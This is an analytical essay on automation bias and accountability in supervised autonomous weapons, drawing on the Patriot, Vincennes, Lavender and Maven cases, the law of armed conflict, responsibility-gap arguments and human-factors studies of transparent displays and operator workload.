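During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. According to Cummings and colleagues, a Patriot destroyed a British Tornado on 23 March 2003. Two days later, the pilot of an American F-16 got a warning that a hostile radar was targeting him and fired a missile at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery. On 2 April, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that was returning from a mission.

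Patriot had an approval mode, but crews typically left the system in veto mode, which gave them about 15 seconds to reject an engagement. Cummings and colleagues consider this too short to both recognise a false target and check by other means whether an aircraft is friendly. The crews also had little context. When Patriot batteries operated close together, their radars could produce "ghost" targets on one another's screens.

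The ghost targets show that having more machines can cause errors in a way the four-link chain leaves out. In this case, adding machines to an area gave the operators false information more than it overloaded them. Even a crew with plenty of time and only one battery to watch could have seen a target that wasn't there.

The evidence that Patriot operators relied too heavily on the system is strong, since the US Army itself described its soldiers as "100% reliant" on it. The Army also admitted that it had no standard for Patriot training, that its procedures for the automatic mode were unclear, and that operators commonly lost track of the aircraft around them. Horowitz and Kahn likewise blame both human and machine failures, including the established practice of using the automatic settings by default. Much of the reliance was therefore the organisation's choice, and even a more sceptical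 operator would have had only 15 seconds to act.

The two shootdowns are good evidence that a short time to veto an engagement can fail to protect friendly aircraft. They are much weaker evidence about one person supervising many weapons, because each involved a Patriot unit engaging a single aircraft, and because poor training, false targets and little time were all present at once. We can't tell from these cases whether a crew responsible for half as many missiles would have stopped either shootdown.

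### USS Vincennes in 1988

The Vincennes's crew made nearly the opposite mistake when they shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues class the case as algorithm aversion. They write that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own wrong judgement instead.

Puscas's account is kinder to the crew because it blames the display. If the display misled the controllers, they did not knowingly overrule the machine. The two accounts disagree about how clearly the system presented the right answer, but in neither did the crew approve an attack because a machine had wrongly recommended it. The crew might not have attacked the airliner if they had relied more on the system's data.

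This case also involved one suspected target and a whole crew, so it is not evidence of what happens when one person has too many weapons to supervise. But it does show that teaching people to doubt machines is not enough to make them safe supervisors, because under stress they may replace a correct identification with a wrong one of their own.

People can also misidentify targets without machine advice. In 1994, two American F-15 pilots mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq for Iraqi Hinds and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. Cummings and colleagues report that the second pilot was unsure of the identification but backed up the first. The crew of an airborne control aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, yet told the fighter pilots that no flights should be there. Neither the pilots' visual checks nor the crew's knowledge of the flight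 prevented the error. Any estimate of how many wrong strikes automation causes should be compared with the number people make without it.

### Lavender and Maven

Lavender is software that Israel's military has used in Gaza to recommend people as targets. Early reports claimed that human reviewers had only seconds, widely quoted as 20, to decide on each recommendation. That might be enough time to tell a launcher from a lorry in a clear picture, but judging whether a particular man is a combatant depends on records and behaviour that no single picture shows.

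Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably incorrect. Citing a 2024 Washington Post investigation, they say that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had chosen to accept under their rules of engagement. They say this only in a footnote, so it doesn't establish how long the reviews took.

The two versions imply different kinds of reliance. If reviewers had 20 seconds, they may have deferred to the machine because they had no time to check its recommendations. If commanders set the acceptable level of confidence, much of the reliance came before any reviewer looked at a name. Suppose commanders accept every recommendation with a 90% chance of being correct. About 100 of every 1,000 recommendations will then be wrong, and a reviewer whose job is only to confirm that each score is high enough will approve those too, however long she takes.

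Kahn and colleagues distinguish automation bias from a second danger, that procedures may require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. In that case, the senior officers who wrote the procedures have caused the error, and training the reviewers to be more alert would do little good.

American forces have used a targeting system called Maven so that a small staff can handle more targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people using it matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, which helped the United States attack thousands of targets quickly.

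The claim about numbers is a warning about this kind of growth in volume, in which about a hundredth of the people do comparable work. But the comparison measures output, and Kahn and colleagues don't report how many wrong recommendations the staff accepted or caught. Twenty people with good software may have made fewer mistakes than 2,000 without it, or they may have made more and noticed fewer.

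Neither system involves one person supervising many weapons, because both only help people choose targets. A reviewer with a long list could be as short of time as an operator with twelve munitions, but she does not have to track where the weapons are.

### Zaporizhzhia in July 2026

No operator was flying the Russian drone that killed three civilians at a petrol station, so operator overload was not a factor. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks and that it steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip. It failed to clear a building and exploded near where the civilians were sheltering.

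On this account, the drone could have killed people near its path even if the software recognised the tanks correctly and mistook no one for a tank. Someone watching the video might have seen them and diverted the drone, but only with a working link and enough time.

The details are uncertain. The Outlook India summary and Castellanos-Jankiewicz's opinion piece both draw on a New York Times investigation, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They also differ slightly on whether the operators chose only the petrol station or also the propane tanks.

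Both versions involve a single drone, and nobody could accept or reject its choice once it was flying without a link. From that point the operators relied on it completely, even though they had only one weapon to think about.

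## Who answers for a wrong strike

Nobody could stop the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia once it was flying without a link, but people had chosen where to send it and launched it. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) explain in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that everyone who plans, decides on or carries out an attack must apply the law of armed conflict, and that these people, not the weapon, answer for violations. Yet when one operator directs twelve munitions, a strike can break the law even though nobody involved has committed a crime.

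### What the law requires in an attack

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel are not parties to it, but many of its rules on attacks bind them as customary law.

Articles 48 and 51 contain the rule of distinction, under which armed forces may attack only combatants, civilians directly taking part in the fighting, and military objectives such as the launchers. Article 51 also contains the rule of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The major may therefore have to spare a real launcher because it is right next to a clinic. Boulanin and colleagues point out that both the harm and the advantage are hard to quantify, and that nobody can set a fixed ratio for weighing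 one against the other.

Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and to choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible. They must also call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. These duties are not equally strict, according to CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions*, part of a legal guide from a NATO-accredited research centre. A staff shortage may excuse the major from some checking, but it does not let him continue an attack after he learns that the target is a bakery van.

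An outline by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) includes a duty to select the target that endangers civilians least when several would give a similar advantage. This duty matters for munitions that choose their own order of attack, because software that sends them first to the nearest launcher, or to the one with the highest score, does not compare the danger to civilians.

The duty to call off an attack applies when the problem "becomes apparent", and a bus beside a launcher is not apparent to an operator who sees only a label. An operator could therefore escape the duty by not looking. The duty to verify partly closes this loophole by requiring her to look as far as is feasible.

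The duties also continue after the major gives his order. In remarks published by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law in Sanremo (IIHL, 2021), a speaker said that the duty to take precautions usually lasts until the attack, and sometimes through it, and that it falls on people who have both the authority and the practical ability to act. Some states have declared that certain precautions concern only commanders above a given rank, but the speaker saw no basis for this in the treaty. In the twelve-munition case, the operator has a better view than the major but less authority. Unless she may stop a munition without asking him, neither of them has both the authority and the practical ability to act.

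### One approval for twelve munitions

The major approves the attack once, for twelve munitions and ninety minutes. Whether one approval is enough depends partly on what counts as a single attack. Article 49 defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence, but does not specify how long one attack can last or how many weapons it can include.

Boulanin and colleagues describe one interpretation in which an attack starts whenever an autonomous weapon detects or selects a target. The major would then have approved a dozen future attacks without knowing where any of them would take place. Boulanin and colleagues prefer to say that the attack starts when someone activates the weapon, because from then on the weapon endangers anything in the area that matches its target profile.

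If the attack starts at activation, one approval can sometimes meet the duties. A commander who orders an artillery barrage also makes one assessment for many shells. If the launchers are in a fenced depot, scouts have confirmed that no civilians are inside, and the munitions have ten minutes to strike, the major knows enough at the start to judge the whole attack. Some lawyers go further and argue that Article 57 requires a certain analysis but does not require a human to do it, so a good enough weapon could eventually do the later checks itself.

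An attack across a town over ninety minutes is much harder to approve in advance. Suppose there are launchers at twelve sites, all clear of civilians at the start, and each site has a 2% chance of civilians arriving in any ten minutes. After ten minutes, a single site has a 98% chance of still being clear. After ninety minutes, there is an 89% chance that civilians have arrived at one or more of the twelve, and that the town no longer matches the assessment the major relied on when he approved the attack.

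Article 51 also forbids bombardments that treat clearly separate military objectives in a town as a single objective. The rule addresses area bombing, and munitions that each dive on one launcher don't obviously break it. But it suggests that putting all twelve sites in the same order doesn't excuse an attacker from assessing each one.

Many experts think better software could not remove the need for human assessment. At a 2019 workshop that Boulanin and colleagues held, one group argued that the law requires people to make judgements about context and value, however capable the weapon is. Those who expected technology to solve the problem still agreed that, for now, users must limit how and where they use such weapons and keep some ability to supervise them.

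A single approval could therefore be lawful for twelve munitions over an empty depot but unlawful for two over a market. In the town, it is defensible only if someone can keep checking the sites and call off individual strikes, so whether the major's approval is defensible depends on how many sites the operator can actually watch.

### The operator

Suppose munition 4 destroys the truck carrying the drainage pipe, killing the driver and two people leaving the bakery. The screen had labelled the truck "rocket launcher, 91%", and the operator approved the strike after five seconds.

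The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. The operator thought she was attacking a launcher, so she did not have that intent. A mistake about the facts is a defence when it removes the intent the crime requires, even if a more careful person would not have made it.

A prosecutor might have more success with recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. Protocol I requires states to punish wilful attacks on civilians, and in 2003 judges of the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the Galić case that "wilful" attacks include reckless ones. The International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, and its judges have mostly held that recklessness is not enough. Whether a commander is tried for a reckless strike could therefore depend on the court.

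Recklessness also requires that the operator was aware of the risk. If she knew that one label in ten was wrong and had stopped opening the video feeds, the case against her would be fairly strong. If she looked at the video and saw a launcher because the label had told her to expect one, she was careless but did not knowingly take the risk. Automation bias is therefore a better defence than complacency. In veto mode, the charge would be that the operator did nothing, so the prosecutor would also have to show that she had a real chance to stop the strike.

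She did know about the remaining 9%. Soldiers are rarely certain, and the duty to verify doesn't specify what percentage of certainty they need. But if the scores are accurate and she approves a hundred such proposals, about nine will be wrong, and the chance that none is wrong is less than one in ten thousand. She could be practically certain that she would hit some civilian vehicles without intending to hit any particular one. Criminal courts usually examine particular attacks, so they may miss a fault that is clear only across a hundred of them.

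An American attack in 2015 led to a similar result without any autonomous weapon. An AC-130 gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing at least 42 people, after its crew mistook the hospital for a building held by the Taliban. The US military found violations of the law of armed conflict and disciplined 16 people. It said the attack was not a war crime because nobody had intended to strike a hospital.

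The operator's signature on the strike log may also be poor evidence that she weighed the decision. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes an American delegation to the United Nations talks, which said that an operator who presses a button by reflex to approve recommended strikes exercises little, if any, judgement. The delegation was arguing against making manual control the test of good practice.

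### The commander

The major planned the attack, so he has his own duties under Article 57. If he had ordered the strike on the truck knowing it was a plumber's, he would be guilty in his own right. He didn't, so a prosecutor would face the same problem of intent as with the operator.

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is also criminally responsible for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known of them and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The Rome Statute uses the "should have known" standard for military commanders. Other tribunals have asked whether the commander had information that gave him reason to know, which is somewhat harder to prove.

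The doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate, and here there may not be one. The operator probably lacked the required intent, and a munition cannot commit a crime. If she did lack intent, the major is not liable under the doctrine either, however badly he supervised her. Judges cannot treat the munition as a subordinate by analogy, because the Rome Statute forbids them to extend the definition of a crime in that way.

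Command responsibility would be easier to apply if the operator's conduct was itself criminal. Suppose the log showed that she spent two seconds approving each of forty strikes, some of them on vehicles she knew were civilian. If the major read that log every evening, he knew enough to intervene.

Devitt uses "command responsibility" more broadly, for a commander who meets the conditions of moral and legal responsibility. She holds that a person is legally responsible only if they direct the system's activities and are accountable for its behaviour. The major could well be responsible in this sense for the deaths at the bakery and still be innocent under the criminal doctrine.

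### Choosing too many munitions

It may be better to look for fault in the major's decision to give one operator twelve munitions than in the five seconds at the screen. Article 57 requires feasible precautions in the choice of methods as well as weapons, and the number of munitions per operator is part of the method.

Suppose each munition proposes a target every two minutes. Twelve munitions then produce six proposals a minute, and at twenty seconds per check the operator can check at most half of them. The major can work this out before launch. If he still orders the attack in veto mode, he has accepted that about half the strikes will go ahead without a proper check. Unlike the operator, he had time to think before deciding, and the staffing plan is written evidence of what he knew.

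He could reply that nothing else was feasible. States generally understand "feasible" to mean what is practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones. If the launchers were about to fire on a city and he had one operator left, sending twelve poorly supervised munitions might have been better than letting the launchers fire or shelling the town with unguided rockets. This is a serious defence if true. But he would also have to explain why he did not send five munitions, which would have taken 50 seconds of each minute to check, or use approval mode and accept that some launchers would escape.

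The major may not have chosen the ratio of munitions to operators, either. A ministry may have bought consoles designed for twelve munitions, and a headquarters may have cut the crews to one person years before the attack. Article 57 covers those who plan or decide on an attack, and it is doubtful whether that includes a procurement official. But Article 36 requires states to review whether using a new weapon would be unlawful, so a state that never tested the ratio may have broken that duty.

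An unmanageable ratio can therefore be a breach in itself, and it is often easier to prove than what an operator was thinking. It is less likely to lead to a war crime conviction, because the Rome Statute does not list failure to take precautions as a crime. The statute does cover launching an attack in the knowledge that civilian harm will be clearly excessive, but the major would have known only that mistakes were likely. Military discipline for neglect of duty is a more realistic outcome.

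### The developer and the state

The company that trained the software on too few pictures of plumbers' trucks did more to cause this mistake than the major did. But its engineers did not plan the attack or intend civilians to die, and they may have finished their work years before the war. To convict the engineers of helping with a war crime, a prosecutor would usually need to show that a war crime took place and that they meant to help, or at least knew they were helping.

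A civil lawsuit does not require proof of intent, but it can fail for other reasons. In the United States, the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in Boyle v. United Technologies protects a military contractor from design-defect claims if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. A developer who reports that one label in ten is wrong therefore shifts much of the responsibility to the buyer, but loses this protection if it hides the figure.

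In principle, the state is easier to hold responsible, because nobody has to identify a guilty person. Under Article 91 of Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. If the operator, the major and the ministry each made a small mistake, all three mistakes are attributable to the same state.

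State responsibility still requires a violation. If the army tested the software well, gave the operator enough time and had good reason to think the truck was a launcher, the three deaths may be a lawful accident. Even when there is a violation, the families may have no court to go to. The International Court of Justice can hear cases only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. In 2012 it held that Italian courts could not hear claims against Germany for wartime crimes, because states are immune from such suits. A state can also pay compensation and apologize while nothing changes for the people who set the ratio of weapons to operators.

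### The responsibility gap

Philosophers have argued that weak courts are not the only cause of such failures. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias considered machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. We normally hold a machine's maker or user responsible because that person could know and control what it would do. If the machine changes its own rules through experience, neither the maker nor the user can predict its behaviour, so Matthias argues that it would be unjust to blame them, and we cannot blame the machine either.

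Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer robots* (2007). He considered whether the programmers, the commander or the machine could be held responsible for a war crime committed by a highly autonomous weapon. The programmers may have warned of its limits, and they do not control what it chooses. The commander's orders do not fully determine its choices either, and the more autonomous it is, the less fair it is to blame the commander. The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow held that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for civilian deaths, and concluded that using such weapons is unethical. He compared them to child soldiers, who act on their own but are not fully responsible for what they do.

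One reply is that a commander can foresee the risk of a wrong strike without knowing which strike will go wrong. The major could know that one label in ten was wrong and that the town was full of trucks, even though he could not know that munition 4 would target the plumber's truck. Similarly, the owner of a dangerous dog is responsible when it bites, even if he could not have predicted whom it would bite. States took a similar position in United Nations talks in 2019, when they agreed that accountability cannot pass to machines.

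Another reply, from Deborah Johnson's *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2014), is that whether a responsibility gap opens depends on human choices about design and practice, not on how complicated the technology is. An army could assign responsibility in advance by requiring a named officer to approve the error rate, the area and the number of munitions per operator, and to answer for the results.

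This would not satisfy everyone who finds Sparrow's argument persuasive. The officer would be responsible for taking a risk, which is a lesser wrong than killing three people on purpose. If he took a reasonable risk with a well-tested weapon, nobody would be to blame for the deaths, and it would be unfair to punish him simply because somebody must be punished.

But deaths without a culprit also happen when people choose every target. A pilot can make an honest and reasonable mistake, and we do not usually conclude that using pilots is unethical. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether such a death is worse when a machine made the mistake. Sparrow's argument is most convincing for a machine that sets its own aims or keeps learning in the field. It is fairly weak for a munition that scores launchers with a known error rate, where people chose the threshold score, the town and the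 time. It is weaker still for the number of munitions one operator supervises, since no machine decides that number.

### Blame and distance at the screen

In practice, investigators may easily find someone to blame, because the operator's name is on the approval. Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame and protect the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

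*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) describes a civilian example from an Israeli dairy. When an alert says that a milk container is empty, the control-room operator starts a cleaning cycle. If the alert is false, the detergent ruins the milk. Only about one alert in 4,000 is false, and to check one, the operator has to leave the room for 15 minutes and climb the container.

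By Douer and colleagues' figures, an operator who suspects an alert is false still has a 99.8% chance of being wrong. Her expected loss from obeying it is about 11 shekels, while a check costs about 750 on average, so she does best to obey every time. They calculate that her unique contribution to the decision is then zero, because the alert determines what she does.

They told five people at the dairy a story about a worker and a costly false alert. The control-room operator thought the worker had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor, the quality manager and the finance chief held the worker fully responsible, and a production worker took a similar view.

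Five people are too few to show how common this is. The critics also rightly noted that the worker in the story could have called the shift supervisor, who had filled the container half an hour earlier. The calculation leaves out this option, which would have taken far less time than a 15-minute climb. A munitions operator might likewise be at fault for not asking for a second camera angle, even if a full check was impractical. The result of the dairy calculation would also change if a family, rather than some milk, would be lost. With an alert that reliable, a check is worth making if the mistake would be more than about 440 times as bad as the delay, and three lives surely matter more than 440 twenty-second delays.

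Cummings, who also ran the missile and drone experiments, used the term "moral buffer" for the psychological distance that an interface can create between people and the consequences of their actions. She worried that an operator who clicks "accept" on a machine's proposal might feel that the machine made the decision, and so take less care over it.

The crumple zone and the buffer can affect the same strike. Douer and colleagues report that in their earlier laboratory work, people assigned more responsibility to someone else than to themselves in the same situation. The operator may feel that the software chose the truck, while the major and the public feel that she did. She would then take less care before the strike, and the army could easily blame her afterwards.

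### Measuring the operator's share

In their ResQu model, Douer and Meyer define the operator's responsibility as her unique share in determining the outcome:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the outcome, here whether a vehicle is attacked, and Y is the software's label. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero. H(Z) is how uncertain the outcome is to someone who knows nothing about the case, and H(Z | Y) is how uncertain it remains once they know the label.

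Suppose the software labels half of all vehicles as launchers. If the operator always follows the label, what happens is fully predictable from it, so H(Z | Y) and her share are both zero. If she ignores it completely, the label is no help in predicting what happens, and her share is 100%. If she overrules 10% of each kind of label, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain out of 1, so her share is 47%.

When Douer and Meyer apply the model to weapons, the operator's share of responsibility falls below 20% if the software is more than twice as good as she is at telling targets from non-targets. Her share can be much higher if she values the outcomes differently from the designers. With software three times as sensitive as she is, it rises from less than 10% to 40–50% when their preferences differ greatly. An operator who cares more about avoiding civilian deaths than the designers did would overrule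 the software more often. The model doesn't account for time, so it gives the same share in approval mode and veto mode and can't show how a 30-second time limit affects her control.

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the predictions on 60 students. The students judged whether rectangles of varying height were intact or defective factory products, with advice from a classifier. Douer and Meyer controlled how accurate the students could be on their own by changing how much the two kinds of product overlapped in height. They used two classifiers, one right 87% of the time and the other 69%.

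| Student | Classifier | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Less accurate | More accurate | 12% | 46% |
| More accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| More accurate | More accurate | 47% | 60% |

The largest gap is in the second row. These students should have left nearly everything to the classifier, but they contributed almost four times as much as the model predicted. They would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and following the classifier's advice. This is some evidence against the fear that people rely too much on a good machine, though a student sorting rectangles for points is in a very different situation from an operator under fire.

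It also shows why the share does not measure merit or blame. The formula counts any departure from the software's label as a human contribution, even a bad one. An operator who overruled one label in ten at random would get the same 47% as one who overruled the same number after careful study.

A share of zero is just as ambiguous, because the operator might have followed a nearly perfect machine for good reasons or might have been asleep in veto mode. If she was asleep, people would blame her because she contributed nothing when it was her job to watch. Douer and Meyer distinguish causal responsibility from role responsibility, which concerns a person's assigned duties, and from legal and moral responsibility.

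The share is also an average over many decisions, so an investigator can't calculate it for the truck at the bakery. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) propose two other measures for a single event. One estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the person, and the other how reasonable the decision was, given what the person knew.

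In their example, a fifth of all cases are real signals. The system reports a signal, and that report alone would put the probability that it is real at 72%. The person's own observation points strongly the other way, and the two sources together put the probability at 8%. The person rejects the signal, which turns out to be real. By the first measure, the person contributed 79% of the information and so largely caused the bad outcome. The decision was still entirely reasonable by the second measure, because a rejection on this evidence would be wrong only 8% of the time.

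The measure of reasonableness is closer to what a court would want to know, but it depends on the values someone assigns to each outcome. In the example, a missed signal counts as twice as bad as a false alarm. An army could make nearly any strike look reasonable by assigning a small enough penalty to hitting a civilian truck. The score also depends on the scale of the values. In the example, accepting the signal scores almost zero for reasonableness, but it would score 20% if every value were a tenth as large, even though nothing else about the choice would change.

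Both measures also start from the information the operator had. If she had only a poor picture and five seconds, approving the strike on the truck might count as reasonable. To assess the major, an investigator would have to ask why the operator had no better picture and no more time.

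## Displays, training and limits meant to preserve human judgement

To give operators a better picture and more than five seconds to decide, an army can change their displays, working procedures or training, or the limits on the attack. A better display can restore context the operator has lost, while a cap on munitions limits the demands on her attention. Some measures do neither and only record that a person was present.

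### Showing the machine's reasons

Researchers call a display transparent if it shows what the software is doing and why. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes three levels. The first shows the machine's current state, goals and plans. The second adds its reasoning, and the third adds its predictions and how uncertain they are. For munition 9, the first level might read "attacking launcher, north side", the second "nearest munition, label score 91%", and the third "impact in 40 seconds, 10% chance of a miss".

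Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested three levels of software transparency on people who each directed several unmanned vehicles of different kinds. Each participant did eight missions at each level, and for every mission the software recommended a first-choice plan and a backup. In three of the eight, the software was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. With more transparency, participants performed better and trusted the software more, and their workload and response times did not increase.

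This is encouraging for an operator who has heard from the major that the clinic is open and can see that the software's plan ignores it. A display of the software's reasons helps her less if nobody has told her about the clinic, because it can include only what the software detected. It may explain the choice of launcher perfectly and still leave out the queue at the clinic door.

Other experiments have mostly had similar results. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 of them, more than half on military tasks. In three, people who saw more of the software's reasoning made more correct decisions about its proposals. Transparency increased workload in only two of the 17. But in one study, people managing several vehicles responded more slowly when the software was more transparent, and in another,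 nuclear plant operators with extra displays of the automation's activity noticed fewer deviations and checked less. Twelve of the studies used people who were not experts in the task.

The 2018 paper on transparency describes an experiment on classifying targets that is closer to the munitions case. People who saw the sensors' accuracy and uncertainty classified more targets correctly, but they took longer and had a higher workload. The extra time could use up much of a 30-second veto window.

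In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), performance rose when the display showed uncertainty, but usability appeared to fall. An army that chose displays by operators' preferences could therefore pick one that led to worse performance.

Trust based on understanding may also be safer than trust based on a good record. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* describes a study with a simulated drone swarm. People whose trust came mainly from the swarm's reliability relied on it more, while trust from transparency led to more correct rejections.

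### Explaining several decisions at once

Explanations take time to read, which becomes a bigger problem when several machines give them at once. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, studied this with recordings of four simulated rescue drones. When a drone changed its behaviour, for example because it had detected a possible person, the screen displayed the reason. Seventy-eight online workers each watched one recording of about 90 seconds, and seven people with drone experience watched all five. Afterwards, both groups answered questions about what was happening.

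When two drones reported events at once, 64% of the online workers given short explanations followed both events, compared with 48% of those given detailed ones. Each recording had only about 16 viewers on average, so the gap amounts to two or three people. Checking changed much more with the number of drones reporting. Just over 80% of viewers looked at a drone's video, or said they wanted to, when it was the only one reporting, but only about 20% looked at both videos when two drones reported. This supports the claim that people check less when more machines need their attention, although the viewers were watching recordings and had no controls.

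The viewers also tended to believe the drones. In one recording, a drone tracked an object that it had mistaken for a person. Viewers correctly answered 23% of the questions about the situation, compared with 62.5% for a recording in which a drone correctly reported mist. Five of the seven experts believed the object was a person.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that the explanations made automation bias worse. Their evidence is weak, because every recording included an explanation and the drone's mistake might have fooled just as many people without it. The closest comparison is between two recordings in which one drone wrongly reported mist. Viewers got 39.5% of the questions right with short explanations and 32% with detailed ones, a small difference between small groups.

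Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend showing no more than four facts about the drones' decisions, because viewers could report about four. They also recommend showing details only for decisions that are uncertain or could endanger the mission. The limit of four seems sensible, but leaving out details when the software is confident could hide its mistakes. This happened in their own experiment, where the software reported non-existent mist with such high confidence that the screen left out the details. The same rule would leave out the details if the software were 97% confident that a plumber's truck was a rocket launcher.

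A blinking request for help worked better. Six of the seven experts noticed when a drone had a mechanical failure and signalled for a human to take over. But a munition that misidentifies a pipe as a rocket won't send that signal, because it hasn't detected an error.

### Thirty seconds for each target

Suppose all twelve munitions propose a target at the same moment, and properly reviewing each vehicle and its surroundings takes 30 seconds. The operator would need six minutes to review them all.

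In veto mode, where each munition attacks after 30 seconds unless stopped, the commander has time to review one target, and the other eleven munitions dive without review. In approval mode, all twelve wait for her decision, which takes three and a quarter minutes on average. If she wants them to strike together, her first review is five and a half minutes old by the time she finishes the last. A bus travelling at 30 kilometres an hour covers 2.75 kilometres in that time, so she would have to check the early targets again.

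Approval mode weakens the link between missing context and reliance on the machine. It gives the operator no extra information, but it stops a munition from attacking just because she was looking elsewhere. While munitions wait for her approval, some launchers will drive away or fire first, and some munitions will run out of power. A compromise would be to start each veto clock only when she opens the proposal, so that the eleven she has not opened would wait.

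Some evidence also suggests that taking part in decisions helps people understand them. In *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (2020), operators understood groups of robots better when they were more involved in the robots' decision procedure, even though some of their interventions were undesirable.

Approval can easily become a habit, though. Longo describes how organisations turn oversight requirements into prompts that operators must confirm, leaving the operators formally responsible but with little practical chance to object. At five seconds each, the operator could approve all twelve strikes in a minute. Unless someone checked the timestamps, the log would look as good as one from an operator who took six minutes.

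### Opening the picture and giving a reason

The software could lock the "approve" button until the operator has opened the munition's picture. This would give her some of the missing context, provided that the picture shows the whole scene and not just the box around the vehicle. The software could also hide its label until she has entered her own judgement, so that the label could not influence what she saw. The West Point cadets similarly gave their answers before they saw any advice. The army would also get a running count of how often she and the software disagreed, which could reveal that the software was performing badly in this town.

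The lock cannot make the operator look carefully, and it does not help if jamming has made the picture unreadable. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend a milder measure, which is to prompt the operator to inspect the video when the software's confidence is low. They expect this to work better than showing a confidence score, but they did not test it and acknowledge that it would add to the operator's mental load.

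Some procedures also require a written reason. A menu entry such as "target confirmed" takes one click and adds nothing. A question such as "What is within 50 metres of the vehicle?" is more useful because she has to look at the street to answer it honestly. If each answer takes ten seconds, reviewing twelve targets takes eight minutes instead of six.

Having to answer for a decision seems to make people more careful. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people made fewer automation bias errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. The effect probably depends on what people are accountable for, since an operator whose superiors count destroyed launchers has a reason to approve attacks quickly.

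Longo recommends that logs record the reasons available at the time as well as the outcome. This would help the investigator at the bakery, but it would have helped the driver of the truck only if writing down the reason had made the operator look at the pipe.

### Giving work to the software or to other people

Software can also take over tasks when the operator is overloaded. Longo describes systems that estimate a person's mental state from brain activity, heart rate, breathing and eye movements, and then adjust how much the machines do on their own. Handing the flying to software protects the operator's attention, but handing over approvals removes her judgement when many targets have appeared at once and she knows least about each. It would be safer for the software to delay new proposals until she catches up.

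The extra automation can also make people complacent. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* reports that this happened in experiments with RoboLeader, a planning program that managed a team of robots for one person, when the program had a high level of autonomy.

Longo has other worries about these systems. Operators may not understand why the level of autonomy has changed, and they may get too little practice with difficult cases to keep their judgement sharp. Software trained on typical operators may misread someone whose mind works differently. An employer could also use the measurements for discipline or promotion. One modest remedy is to have the screen state the operator's current role, such as gatekeeper for attacks.

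Adding people is simpler. One person could task the munitions, others could review targets, and a legal adviser could handle the hard cases. If the twelve munitions again produce six proposals a minute, and each takes 30 seconds to review, three reviewers would have to work without a pause. The twelve munitions would then need four people, plus the legal adviser. Targets would get more attention, but the army would lose most of the saving in staff.

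Having two people review the same target adds less protection than it appears to, because the same blurred picture and label can mislead both. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) found in *Automation Bias and Errors* that two-person crews in a flight simulation followed wrong automated advice as often as people working alone.

A team that divides its work also has to share information. *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2021) notes that people who share robots also need to share information about them, and that coarse information often harms performance while detailed information tends to increase mental load. The crew that knew about the Black Hawks over Iraq did not tell the fighter pilots. Similarly, a legal adviser who hears only "launcher, north side" cannot weigh the danger to a nearby clinic.

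### Limits set before launch

The commander can also restrict the attack in advance. Puscas summarises three kinds of control that Boulanin and colleagues proposed: limits on the weapon, such as the types of target it may attack; limits on the environment where it operates; and human supervision during use. The first two still apply after the radio link fails, as long as the munitions stay within those limits.

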